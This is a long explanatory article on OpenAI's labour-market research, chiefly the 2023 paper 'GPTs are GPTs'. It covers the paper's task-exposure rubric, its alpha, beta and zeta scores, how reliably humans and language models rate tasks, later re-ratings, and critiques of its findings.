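# OpenAI's early research on AI and jobs: "GPTs are GPTs" and the measurement of exposure

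## OpenAI's economic research from 2021 to 2024

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, examines how far large language models could affect work in the United States. Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict text, such as the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The title is a pun, because "GPT" stands for "generative pre-trained transformer" but economists had long used it to mean "general-purpose technology". Such a technology spreads through the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as the steam engine did. The authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, assessed whether a language model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time needed for each task in American jobs without lowering quality. They called tasks that met this test "exposed", and estimated that around 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of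 their tasks affected.

To study whether AI is changing employment, researchers need a way to sort occupations into more and less affected ones. Many economists still use the exposure scores from "GPTs are GPTs" for this, although much stronger models have since replaced those of early 2023. The scores are based on an older idea about what a job is, and they came from a small research effort at OpenAI, which had its own reasons for wanting them.

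### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually ask which parts of a job a machine can do, rather than whether it can do the whole job. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, credit this approach to a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who treated an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which suit a given technology better than others. Software that drafts letters, for example, changes only part of a secretary's work. The employer may then want fewer secretaries, which economists call displacement, but the software may also create new tasks that need people, which they call reinstatement. Eloundou and colleagues describe research of this kind, which had found that earlier automation put people in routine, repetitive work at the highest risk of displacement, and that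 the relative decline in their wages widened wage inequality in the US.

To apply the idea across an economy, researchers need a list of tasks. They usually use O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. According to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*, it has 1,016 occupational titles and more than 19,000 task statements, which link to some 2,000 "detailed work activities" that different occupations can share. The statements are short, such as "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems" for computer systems engineers. To get from tasks to numbers of workers, Eloundou and colleagues combined O\*NET with employment and wage figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those figures mostly miss people who are self-employed, undocumented or outside the formal economy, so "the US workforce" in this literature means a slightly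 narrower group than all US workers.

By 2023, several groups had scored occupations for automation. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated a probability of computerisation for each of 702 occupations, using a statistical classifier to extend labels from a subset of them to the rest. They estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk. In 2020, Michael Webb matched patent descriptions to descriptions of workers' tasks. Edward Felten and co-authors linked the capabilities of AI systems to the abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock scored work activities for their "suitability for machine learning". Their rubric, a set of written questions for raters, extended one that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had published the year before.

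The machine-learning rubric is the closest precursor to the 2023 paper, and Daniel Rock worked on both. Crowd workers rated 2,069 work activities against 23 statements, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, but few if any consisted entirely of them. Occupational averages fell in a narrow range, from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.9 for concierges and mechanical drafters, with economists near the middle at 3.46. Individual tasks varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.31 against 0.11 for occupations, so an occupation's average hides much of the variation among its tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that researchers and managers should think less about whole jobs disappearing and more about how firms might regroup tasks into new jobs.

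They also noted that the rubric measured only technical feasibility, not cost, law, custom or the other factors that decide whether a firm adopts a technology. It was based on what machine learning could do at the time, so it would need revision as the field advanced. The field advanced quickly, and a single language model became able to translate, classify and generate code, tasks that had once each required a separate system.

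### From Codex to a research agenda

OpenAI's published work leading to the 2023 paper starts with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code from the hosting site GitHub. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems on the first attempt, and a version of it powered GitHub's Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code as they type. Most of the paper is technical, but it has a short section and an appendix on economics. Pamela Mishkin, one of its many co-authors, later co-wrote the 2023 paper with three others.

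In the appendix, Chen and colleagues already based their analysis on the tasks that make up a job. Citing O\*NET, they noted that besides writing code, engineers confer with colleagues, write design specifications and upgrade existing software, so a tool that writes code could make software only somewhat cheaper. Even with a perfectly accurate model, someone would still have to phrase the request precisely and check the output. More capable tools might displace some programmers, or engineers might use them to write more but sloppier code and lose the time they saved to reviewing and testing.

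Some of the appendix has little to do with jobs. Codex suggested some software packages more often than others, and the authors worried that programmers who relied on its suggestions would entrench packages that were already popular. They did not measure workers' output or pay. They called the analysis "highly preliminary" and offered it mainly to prompt further work, though they suggested that the results might lead researchers to revise their views on whether AI could substitute for highly skilled workers. They added that OpenAI planned to support research on the effects of Codex.

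The following March, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) set out the plan in *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models*. They proposed using Codex as a test case for later, more powerful models. Sam Manning worked at OpenResearch, a separate research organisation, and Mishkin and Tyna Eloundou worked at OpenAI. The other two authors were Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto and Emily Eisner of the University of California, Berkeley.

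They named six outcomes to study. They called productivity, employment and skill development direct effects, and competition between firms, consumer prices and economic inequality indirect effects, reasoning that one usually has to know how a model affects jobs and wages before one can say how it affects inequality. Under employment, for example, they asked which coding tasks Codex would take over and where the freed labour would go, and they considered a case in which demand falls for entry-level coders but rises for senior engineers and managers.

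Most of the studies they had in mind would have measured effects as they happened. Researchers would give Codex to randomly chosen workers, teams or firms and compare their results with those of others, follow teams over several years, or track new skills in job advertisements. The list also included, under employment, better datasets matching job tasks to the capabilities of models. *GPTs are GPTs* became something close to this. Building such a dataset was probably also the easiest item on the list, since it requires neither a partner firm nor waiting for a technology to spread. It can show where a model might affect work, but not the actual effects that the experiments were meant to measure.

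Manning and colleagues wanted the evidence to inform three kinds of decision: whether, when and how developers should release a model; how they should design later models; and what governments should do. The first is striking because it makes effects on the labour market something a company might weigh before releasing a product. But projected economic effects were to be "one of many criteria" that developers could use, and Manning and colleagues set no threshold at which harm to workers would delay a release.

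The authors justified this work by arguing that economic harm belongs under AI safety. They conceded that Codex itself posed no threat of large-scale disruption, but argued that later models might, and that a developer that waited for such a model before learning to measure its effects would be too late. They used the term "socio-economic safety" and listed as dangers a sudden fall in the demand for labour, more frequent job changes and wider inequality. They cited research linking job loss to lasting losses of earnings, worse physical and mental health, family disruption and poorer schooling for the children of those affected. Other research they cited linked sharp changes in labour demand to social unrest.

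That evidence supports the claim that displacement hurts people. It does not show that language models will cause much displacement, and the authors did not say it did. Their case for acting early rests more on OpenAI's aims. The company says it wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company trying to build such systems has strong reason to take their effect on employment seriously.

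### The call for collaborators

Manning and colleagues argued that AI developers should support outside researchers rather than keep this research in-house. Partnership was also practical, because economists lacked data on what happens inside firms that adopt AI, and OpenAI had customers who were adopting it. OpenAI also decided who could use Codex and for what. Manning and colleagues said they would favour projects that were unlikely to happen without OpenAI's help and those that outsiders were best placed to lead.

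OpenAI published a call for expressions of interest on the same day, 3 March 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). It later revised the page, which now mentions ChatGPT, released that November. The revised call is open to researchers at PhD level, including doctoral students. OpenAI offers them credits for using its models, places in a wider group of researchers, and invitations to red-teaming exercises, in which outsiders probe a model for faults. Firms that use the models can also volunteer to take part, and OpenAI hopes eventually to connect researchers with customers whose products directly affect workers.

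OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of who applied or which projects it supported, but the call may still have produced research. At least one outside economist began working more closely with the company. Manning and colleagues thanked Rock for discussions in 2022, and a year later Rock was a co-author of "GPTs are GPTs", though it is unclear whether the call had anything to do with this. By 2026 OpenAI had a newer scheme, the Economic Research Exchange, with more explicit terms. It promises participants independence in study design and analysis but keeps control over other parts of the partnership, requiring them to coordinate publication with the company and ruling out any sharing of users' conversations.

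### The authors of the 2023 paper

Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock contributed equally to *GPTs are GPTs* and are listed alphabetically. Eloundou and Mishkin were at OpenAI, and Manning was affiliated with both OpenAI and OpenResearch. Rock had been at MIT when the machine-learning rubric appeared, but was now at the University of Pennsylvania.

Rock had already scored the whole of O\*NET once. He, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had also argued in 2018 that machine learning was a general-purpose technology, and "GPTs are GPTs" partly repeated that claim about a narrower subject. The OpenAI authors had seen GPT-4 early, and wrote that the model and the products OpenAI's launch partners were building on it had strongly motivated the work. This helps explain why they gave so much weight to software built around a model as well as to the model itself. Their involvement also meant that employees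 of a company with a commercial interest in the results helped write the test used to measure exposure.

Manning later moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's *Sam Manning* page lists a senior research fellowship and earlier work on a randomised trial of a guaranteed income. Manning has since studied how well exposed workers could cope with losing their jobs. Mishkin stayed at OpenAI and led its Economic Research team, which was part of a larger group called AGI Readiness until shortly before October 2024.

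### A chief economist

On 22 October 2024, OpenAI named Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji as its first chief economist (OpenAI, 2024). Chatterji, a professor of business and public policy at Duke University, had been chief economist of the US Department of Commerce and had coordinated the Biden White House's $52 billion programme to support the semiconductor industry.

Within days, Brundage, who had led AGI Readiness, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that Mishkin's Economic Research team would move under Chatterji and that the company would spread the rest of AGI Readiness among other teams. Fortune (2024) saw the break-up as a further sign that OpenAI's focus on safety was shifting, after a year in which around half of its safety staff had left. Brundage's stated reasons for leaving were more personal and included wanting to publish more freely and be less biased. He also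 acknowledged that people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with a financial interest.

Like the 2022 agenda, Chatterji's brief covered jobs and the longer-term labour market. It added economic growth, the global effects of building data centres and other AI infrastructure, and ways to help workers benefit from AI. OpenAI also expected the work to help it serve software developers and help businesses grow. The announcement did not mention that economic research might inform decisions about whether to release a model, an idea central to the 2022 agenda. The announcement is weak evidence of the team's daily work, but the new reporting line also suggests a shift away from release decisions. Economists who had sat with the people preparing for AGI now reported to a chief economist whose stated audience was policymakers, academics and business.

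"GPTs are GPTs" (2023) relied on written descriptions of tasks, whereas OpenAI's later economic analysis (OpenAI, 2025) drew on the use of ChatGPT, which by then handled more than 2.5 billion messages a day. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations, still starts by assessing whether AI can do a meaningful share of each occupation's tasks. It then adds further analysis, and it does not treat the result of that first step as a forecast of displacement.

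## What exposure means and how reliably it can be scored

Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a model could halve the time it takes at equal quality. They treated quality as equal if a third party, usually whoever receives the work, would not notice or care that a model had helped. The test does not measure what happens to the worker. A translator who finishes a contract in half the time might take on more clients or might lose some to cheaper rivals, and the task counts as exposed in both cases.

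### The rubric and its raters

Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop, the usual software and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The imagined model could work with about 2,000 words of context and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it, limits that now look dated. Raters then chose one of four labels.

- E0, no exposure: the model cannot halve the time at equal quality. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as demonstrations in person, also belong here.
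- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, can halve the time. Typical cases are writing, translating, coding and summarising documents of medium length.
- E2, exposure through added software: the model alone may not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would be. Examples include tools that search a company's records or suggest live replies to customer service agents.
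- E3, exposure through images: the task becomes much faster if the system can also view, caption and create images. Eloundou and colleagues merged this label with E2 in all their analyses.

"GPTs are GPTs" calls the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". The researchers chose it partly because they expected adoption to come soonest where the time saved was large, and partly because annotators could interpret it easily. They also set it high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates. In their own trial labelling, most tasks that met the threshold were ones where a model could do the core of the work or nearly all of it.

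"GPTs are GPTs" used a version of O\*NET with 19,265 tasks, each tied to an occupation, and 2,087 detailed work activities. Humans labelled all of the activities but only some of the tasks, and the authors scored the other tasks from the activities linked to them. The authors labelled the clearly physical activities themselves and gave the rest to contractors who had reviewed the output of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for OpenAI. The contractors knew the models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations.

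An early version of GPT-4 labelled every task. Its input included the occupation, which the human raters mostly did not see. The researchers had also reworded the rubric in its prompt to bring its answers closer to a sample of human labels. Some of the agreement between GPT-4 and the humans therefore came from this rewording.

### From labels to occupation scores

O\*NET marks each task as core or supplemental to its occupation. For most of their occupation scores, Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones and scaled the weights to sum to one. Alpha is the total weight of the tasks labelled E1. Beta adds half the weight of the E2 tasks, to allow for the extra investment that new software requires. Zeta adds the full weight of the E2 tasks. "GPTs are GPTs" treats alpha as a lower bound and zeta as an upper bound, and bases most of its results on beta.

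Take an occupation with four core tasks and two supplemental ones:

| Task | Weight | Label | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core task 1 | 0.2 | E1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Core task 2 | 0.2 | E2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Core task 3 | 0.2 | E2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Core task 4 | 0.2 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supplemental task 1 | 0.1 | E1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Supplemental task 2 | 0.1 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
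| Whole occupation | 1.0 | | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Now suppose that every task in an occupation is E2. Its beta is also 0.5, but its alpha is 0 and its zeta is 1, because the model alone speeds up none of the work and software built on it would speed up all of it. Beta is therefore not a count of exposed tasks, although some of the paper's best-known figures come from reading it as one, including the 19% of workers with at least half of their tasks exposed.

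Beta's weights ignore how long each task takes, so it doesn't measure a share of working hours either. Eloundou and colleagues also tried weighting tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings and found no significant change overall, but acknowledged that leaving importance out gave some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

### Borderline tasks

The rubric came with worked examples, and the harder ones show how much the scores depended on the rater's judgement. Scheduling dining reservations, for example, is rated E2. "GPTs are GPTs" concedes that booking services such as Resy already automate this and that a language model might add nothing, but justifies the rating because someone could build a tool for asking the model to book through Resy. It is hard to see how such a tool would halve the time the task takes for a person who already has the app.

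Negotiating purchases or contracts is also labeled E2, on the grounds that each party could transcribe its point of view and let a model resolve the disputes, though many people would first have to accept this new way of working. A rater could just as reasonably have chosen E0, because that label covers tasks with a high degree of human interaction.

For allergists, prescribing medication is E2 because a model can suggest diagnoses and draft prescriptions and case notes. A doctor still makes the final decision, so exposure here does not mean replacement. Whether the task would take half as long depends on how much of the doctor's time goes into the decision rather than the paperwork, and O\*NET's one-line task statement does not include that information.

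Eloundou and colleagues reported that humans and GPT-4 tended to have trouble scoring three kinds of task: those that existing technology can already automate, those where several people would have to change their habits, and those where rules or norms call for human oversight.

Shared work activities caused a different problem. O\*NET links both gambling cage workers and online merchants to the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions". The cage worker cashes cheques and processes credit card advances for patrons, presumably in person, while the merchant emails customers to confirm orders and shipments. A rater who sees only the activity has to give both jobs the same label. The researchers noticed such discrepancies and collected more labels where humans and GPT-4 disagreed strongly.

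### Agreement between humans and GPT-4

Alpha depends only on whether a task is labeled E1, and humans and GPT-4 agreed on this for 80.8% of tasks. Much of this agreement could be due to chance because E1 was a rare label. Humans gave it to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%. Two raters who assigned labels at random at those rates would both choose E1 for 0.15 × 0.14 = 2.1% of tasks and both choose something else for 0.85 × 0.86 = 73.1%, so they would agree on 75.2%.

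The real raters did less than six percentage points better, and the correlation between their labels was only 0.22. The same figures imply that GPT-4 and the humans agreed on E1 for about 5% of all tasks, which is only about a third of the tasks that the humans labeled E1.

| Score | Humans and GPT-4 agree | Expected by chance | Correlation | GPT-4 agrees under two prompts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
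| Alpha | 80.8% | 75% | 0.22 | 91.1% | 0.61 |
| Beta | 65.6% | 39% | 0.59 | 76.0% | 0.71 |
| Zeta | 82.1% | 50% | 0.65 | 82.4% | 0.68 |

The raters largely agreed on which tasks a language model could speed up somehow, which is what zeta measures, but agreed far less on whether it could do so without extra software. Averaging over an occupation's tasks also cancels some of the noise. At the occupation level, beta scores from humans and GPT-4 agreed well, although humans rated the most exposed occupations higher.

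Small changes of wording still mattered. A slightly different prompt lowered GPT-4's average beta across 750 occupations from 0.33 to 0.26.

The two sets of labels could agree and both be wrong. Eloundou and colleagues did not measure how long people took to do tasks with and without a model, and they wrote that neither set should be treated as the definitive truth.

### Re-ratings by newer models

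"GPTs are GPTs" treats the human labels as its primary results, but many later studies have used GPT-4's labels, so it matters whether another model would have given the same answers. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) applied the 2023 rubric to identical tasks with three newer models and found a 3.6-fold spread in mean exposure. According to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), the models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, their means ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and they agreed on 57% to 73% of labels. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, Yin gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure", which is not the same as mean exposure.

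Progress in AI since 2023 might explain why newer models give different answers from GPT-4, but it cannot easily explain such a spread among three models of roughly the same generation. The choice of model also affected the conclusions. In one analysis by Yin and colleagues, the estimated effect of exposure on counties was negative and significant with one model's scores, but positive and insignificant with another's. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Yin and colleagues call the method "circular" because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument, and they recommend that researchers report results from several models.

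Exposure scores are more reliable for ranking jobs than for counting how many are highly exposed. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups. Their study differed from "GPTs are GPTs" in setting the threshold at 25% of task time and asking for probabilities instead of a single label. Rank correlations between the models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. However, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, so an estimate of how many jobs are "highly exposed" depends mostly on the model.

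Henseke and colleagues also varied one feature of the rating process at a time. Repeating the same prompt with the same model barely changed the ranking, with a reliability of 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Switching between versions of Google's models lowered reliability to 0.75, about as much as switching to another company's model did. Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% cut the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but left the order of jobs mostly intact. Ratings made with the original 2023 rubric agreed with the same model's probability-based ratings at only 0.57, which was lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models.

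Averaging the nine models' scores raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, and they have probably all learned from the same public debate about which jobs AI will affect.

Individual labels can be less reliable than these rankings suggest. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and more than 20% of the labels changed. When they gave the models news reports and research abstracts to base their answers on, fewer than 1.6% changed. The evidence made the labels more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

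A high correlation with the 2023 scores can also be misleading. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink built a different measure, an index of how feasible it would be to train an AI system to do each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The 44% of tasks that require a body automatically scored zero. Across occupations, the index correlated at 0.91 with GPT-4's beta, but the correlation fell to 0.38 when the physical tasks were excluded. The correlation with the human version of beta fell from 0.85 to -0.10.

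Most of the overall match therefore reflects agreement that manual work has low exposure. A task can be easy to speed up but hard to train for, so the low figures do not show that beta is wrong. They do show that two exposure scores can correlate strongly just by separating desk work from manual work, however well or badly either distinguishes one desk job from another. The contrast between 0.38 and -0.10 also raises doubts about GPT-4's labels, because language models produced both those labels and the new index, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink acknowledge that the two may share biases.

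### How much to count software that does not exist

Even with the labels fixed, the number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the weight given to E2, which beta sets at one half. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) re-rated O\*NET's tasks with seven openly available models and varied this weight from 0 (equivalent to alpha) to 1 (equivalent to zeta). It then counted the US workers, in millions, whose occupations scored above 0.5.

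| Weight on E2 | GPT-4's 2023 labels | Average of seven newer models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

The 2023 labels thus yield between 5.5 and 74.1 million exposed workers. The weight also determines whether the newer models' labels show more or less exposure than GPT-4's. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3, compared with 12% to 24% for the newer models, and six of the seven newer models used E1 more often than GPT-4 did. This is partly because Mouchel and colleagues updated the rubric, telling the models to assume a 2026 system that can browse the web and use office software, so some tasks that once needed extra software now count as E1.

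The prompt also had a large effect on these scores. The seven models' mean task score was 0.31 when the prompt included retrieved evidence and details about each occupation, and 0.47 when it didn't. The 2023 labels gave 0.35.

Some individual occupations moved much further. In a version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted towards actual use of Anthropic's Claude, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The seven models are fairly small and no outside experts checked their labels, so the new scores are not necessarily more accurate than the old ones. The overall ranking of occupations stayed close to the 2023 one at the half weight, with a correlation of 0.92, but the correlation dropped to 0.54 when only E1 counted.

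Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because the weight reflects a judgment about how much to count software that has not yet been built. That is fair for an index of present exposure, but less convincing for one meant to guide expectations, since researchers can later check which E2 tasks acquired suitable software. Henseke and colleagues tried to infer a weight from British workers' reports of their AI use. The weight was below 0.5 for most of their models, often around a third, but the estimates were imprecise and six of the nine were compatible with 0.5.

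### Jobs that are more than lists of tasks

Eloundou and colleagues foresaw several of these problems. They warned that GPT-4's labels were sensitive to the wording of the rubric, the order of the prompt and the choice of examples. They also thought good labels would require people who do the jobs, or at least know them in depth. More raters and better prompts could reduce both problems.

"GPTs are GPTs" treats jobs as bundles of tasks and acknowledges that if they are not, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". The paper cautions that a list of tasks may leave out tacit skills that a competent worker needs. It also notes that a task may contain sub-tasks that differ in how easily a machine can do them, and that some tasks cannot start until others are finished.

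Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, complain that policy work uses the scores without these caveats. They note that in the study by Yin and colleagues, the models' scores differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix cognitive with physical work. They take this as a sign that task lists fail where judgement, trust and relationships matter. The pattern fits their view but does not establish it, because such jobs may instead contain many tasks close to the 50% line. That would be a weakness of the labels, not of the idea that jobs consist of tasks.

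A better reason to doubt the scores is that they ignore the order in which people do their tasks. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Mert Demirer and co-authors in which AI takes over runs of adjacent steps and firms regroup the remaining steps into new jobs. Two occupations with identical labels, and so identical alpha, beta and zeta, could then fare quite differently if one has exposed tasks that come one after another and the other has them scattered among tasks that only a person can do. Re-rating the same tasks with more models would not reveal this difference. Lund and colleagues suggest that job advertisements and studies of workflows could begin to supply the missing information about task order.

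## What the 2023 paper found and how it was received

From these labels, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations where at least 10% of tasks were exposed, and about 19% were in occupations where at least 50% were. Both figures use the beta measure, and the 19% figure changes greatly under the other two.

| Measure (human labels) | What counts | Workers in occupations above the 50% mark |
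|---|---|---|
| Alpha | The model alone | 3% |
| Beta | The model alone, plus half of what added software could do | 19% |
| Zeta | The model and added software in full | 49% |

Counting tasks instead of workers, "GPTs are GPTs" estimated that the model alone could speed up about 15% of tasks. With added software, the share rose to 47% based on the human labels and 56% based on GPT-4's labels.

The version that *Science* published in 2024 leads with different numbers. In its abstract, Eloundou and colleagues estimate that a model with a simple interface and general training could affect over half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs. The share rises to just over 46% when current and likely future software is included. These figures are the two ends of the range, so they correspond to the 3% and 49% of 2023, not the 19%. The middle of the range barely changed. According to heise online's *Study*, the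 *Science* article still put 80% of workers above the 10% mark and 18.5% above the 50% mark. Leading with the two ends was an improvement because it shows readers how much of the result depends on software.

### Which jobs scored highest

Exposure rose with pay, though with many exceptions in both directions. It also rose with the education, experience and training a job requires, which O\*NET grades in five "job zones".

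| Job zone | Preparation | Examples | Median income | Mean beta (human) | Workers in occupations with beta above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 months | Dishwashers, floor sanders | $30,230 | 0.06 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 to 12 months | Tellers, customer service representatives | $38,215 | 0.16 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 1 to 2 years | Electricians, medical assistants | $54,815 | 0.26 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 2 to 4 years | Database administrators, graphic designers | $77,345 | 0.47 | 34.5% |
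| 5 | 4 years or more | Lawyers, pharmacists | $81,980 | 0.43 | 26.5% |

Exposure stops rising at the fourth level of preparation, and it also varies with the kind of preparation. Jobs that people enter through an apprenticeship had a mean beta of only 0.04, while jobs with no on-the-job training, many of which require a degree, averaged 0.42. Some modestly paid work also scored high. Occupations that typically require some college but no degree had a mean beta of 0.39 and a median income of about $41,000.

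Earlier scores for machine learning in general had not shown higher exposure in better-paid jobs. Daniel Rock told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that this was a surprise and that exposure could help or hurt the workers affected.

Which occupations rank as most exposed depends on the rater and the measure. On the human version of beta, survey researchers came first at 84.4%, followed by writers and authors, interpreters and translators, public relations specialists and, less predictably, animal scientists. On zeta, the human raters scored 15 occupations at 100%, while GPT-4 gave that score to 86. A score of 100% means only that every task could take half as long. The human raters gave mathematicians 100% only when software counted in full, but GPT-4 gave them 100% for the model alone, which looks generous for the models of early 2023.

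Eloundou and colleagues listed 34 occupations in which neither the humans nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks. Almost all are manual, such as stonemasons, dishwashers, motorcycle mechanics, short-order cooks and pile driver operators, but the list also includes athletes.

Exposure by industry followed the same division, high in information processing and low in manufacturing, agriculture and mining. It was only weakly related to an industry's productivity growth since 2012. The authors found this mildly encouraging. If the industries with the fastest productivity growth had also been the most exposed, language models might have worsened cost disease, in which services such as health care and education become relatively more expensive because their productivity lags.

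### Comparison with other scores

The new scores overlapped heavily with older ones, which together with wages explained about 60% to 72% of the variation in exposure across some 680 occupations. Exposure tended to be higher in occupations that scored high on suitability for machine learning, Webb's patent-based measure for software and routine office work. It tended to be lower in those that scored high on Webb's measure for robots, routine manual work and, more weakly, Frey and Osborne's 2013 probability of computerisation. The occupations that looked most vulnerable in 2013 were therefore generally not the ones that looked most exposed ten years later.

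The ability-based score by Felten and co-authors had almost no relationship with the new one in most of these regressions. The two scores could still rank jobs similarly, because each regression held the other measures constant. An older score that carried much the same information as those measures would also have shown little effect.

A better comparison is the update that the same group released in March 2023. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, did not look at tasks at all. They started from ten applications of AI, including translation, image recognition and strategy games, and from the 52 human abilities that O\*NET uses to describe occupations. Crowd workers had judged how closely each application relates to each ability. The exposure of ability *j* is then

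A_j = Σ_i α_i x_ij

where x_ij is the crowd's rating for application *i* and α_i is the weight on that application. An occupation's score is the average of A_j over its abilities, weighted by how prevalent and how important each ability is in that occupation. The original score set every α_i to 1. To isolate language models, Felten and colleagues set the weight on language modelling to 1 and the other nine to 0.

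Telemarketers ranked first, and 14 of the top 20 occupations were university or college teaching jobs in various subjects. None of the five occupations that scored highest on the human version of beta made this top 20. The two studies' findings on pay were consistent, however, with higher wages associated with higher exposure across 708 occupations.

The agreement is reassuring because nobody from OpenAI wrote the second study, but it is not strong confirmation. The new score correlated at 0.979 with the old one, so dropping the other nine applications, such as image recognition and games, hardly changed the order of occupations. A method that ranks occupations in nearly the same order for language models as for AI in general probably measures little more than whether work is mental or physical.

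### Science and critical thinking

To see which skills were associated with exposure, Eloundou and colleagues also regressed each occupation's score on O\*NET's ratings of how important various skills are to it, scaled from 0 to 1. With beta as the exposure measure, the coefficients were 0.62 for programming, 0.47 for writing, −0.23 for science and −0.20 for critical thinking. They inferred that jobs requiring science and critical thinking were less likely to be affected by then-current models.

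The coefficient on critical thinking measures how exposure differs between jobs that need different amounts of critical thinking but equal amounts of writing, reading, programming and other skills. It does not show that jobs requiring a lot of critical thinking have low exposure. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Stonemasons Should Be Fine in the Brave New World* objected at the time that programmers and writers, who both scored high on exposure, think critically as much as anybody.

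The finding has proved a poor guide to which work is safe. Tech Brew (2024) reported that the authors' 2024 *Science* article put "scientists and researchers" at the top of its groups of exposed jobs, ahead of technologists. Both results can be true, because O\*NET's science skill means using scientific rules and methods to solve problems, which matters in many jobs outside research. But few readers of the 2023 paper would have expected scientists to come first. A 2025 study by Dominski and Lee, described by Lund and colleagues, scored occupations against newer models and found that the effects on employment and hours were concentrated in complex reasoning and problem-solving tasks.

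### The case for a general-purpose technology

"GPTs are GPTs" is a pun that states the paper's main theoretical claim, that generative pre-trained transformers are general-purpose technologies. The paper argues this on the grounds that the models improve over time, spread throughout the economy and lead to further inventions.

To argue that language models improve over time, Eloundou and colleagues relied on earlier research and on OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which showed large gains over GPT-3.5 on exams. This was the least controversial of the three premises, and models have continued to improve since.

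As evidence of spread, Eloundou and colleagues used their own scores, which showed exposure at all wage levels, in nearly every industry, and in large and small occupations alike. This shows that language models could be useful almost everywhere, which is necessary for them to spread but does not show that they had. Goldfarb and co-authors had earlier used job advertisements to track the diffusion of machine learning. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that they had not analysed adoption systematically, and pointed instead to commercial surveys and the sudden popularity of ChatGPT.

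"GPTs are GPTs" bases its argument for further inventions on the gap between alpha and zeta. Averaged over all tasks, zeta exceeded alpha by 0.32 on the human labels and by 0.42 on GPT-4's. Since alpha averaged about 0.14, the authors concluded that software built on language models might matter more than twice as much as the models alone. They also expected the economic effect to keep growing even if the models stopped improving, because people would go on building tools around them.

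But for a task to be rated E2, suitable software only had to be "easy to imagine". Zeta therefore reflects what people familiar with language models could imagine in early 2023, and the gap is not a count of inventions. Nobody had to check whether such software existed, whether it worked, or whether anyone would pay for it. A more imaginative rater would have produced more evidence for the premise than a cautious one.

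Some of the gap also reflects the limits set for the imagined model, such as the length of text it could take in. The paper also counted image processing as added software, although GPT-4 could already process images. When a later model handles long documents or images unaided, the tasks that require this move from E2 to E1 and the gap shrinks, even though nobody outside the AI company has invented anything. Some of the evidence for the third premise therefore reflects improvement in the model itself, which is the first premise.

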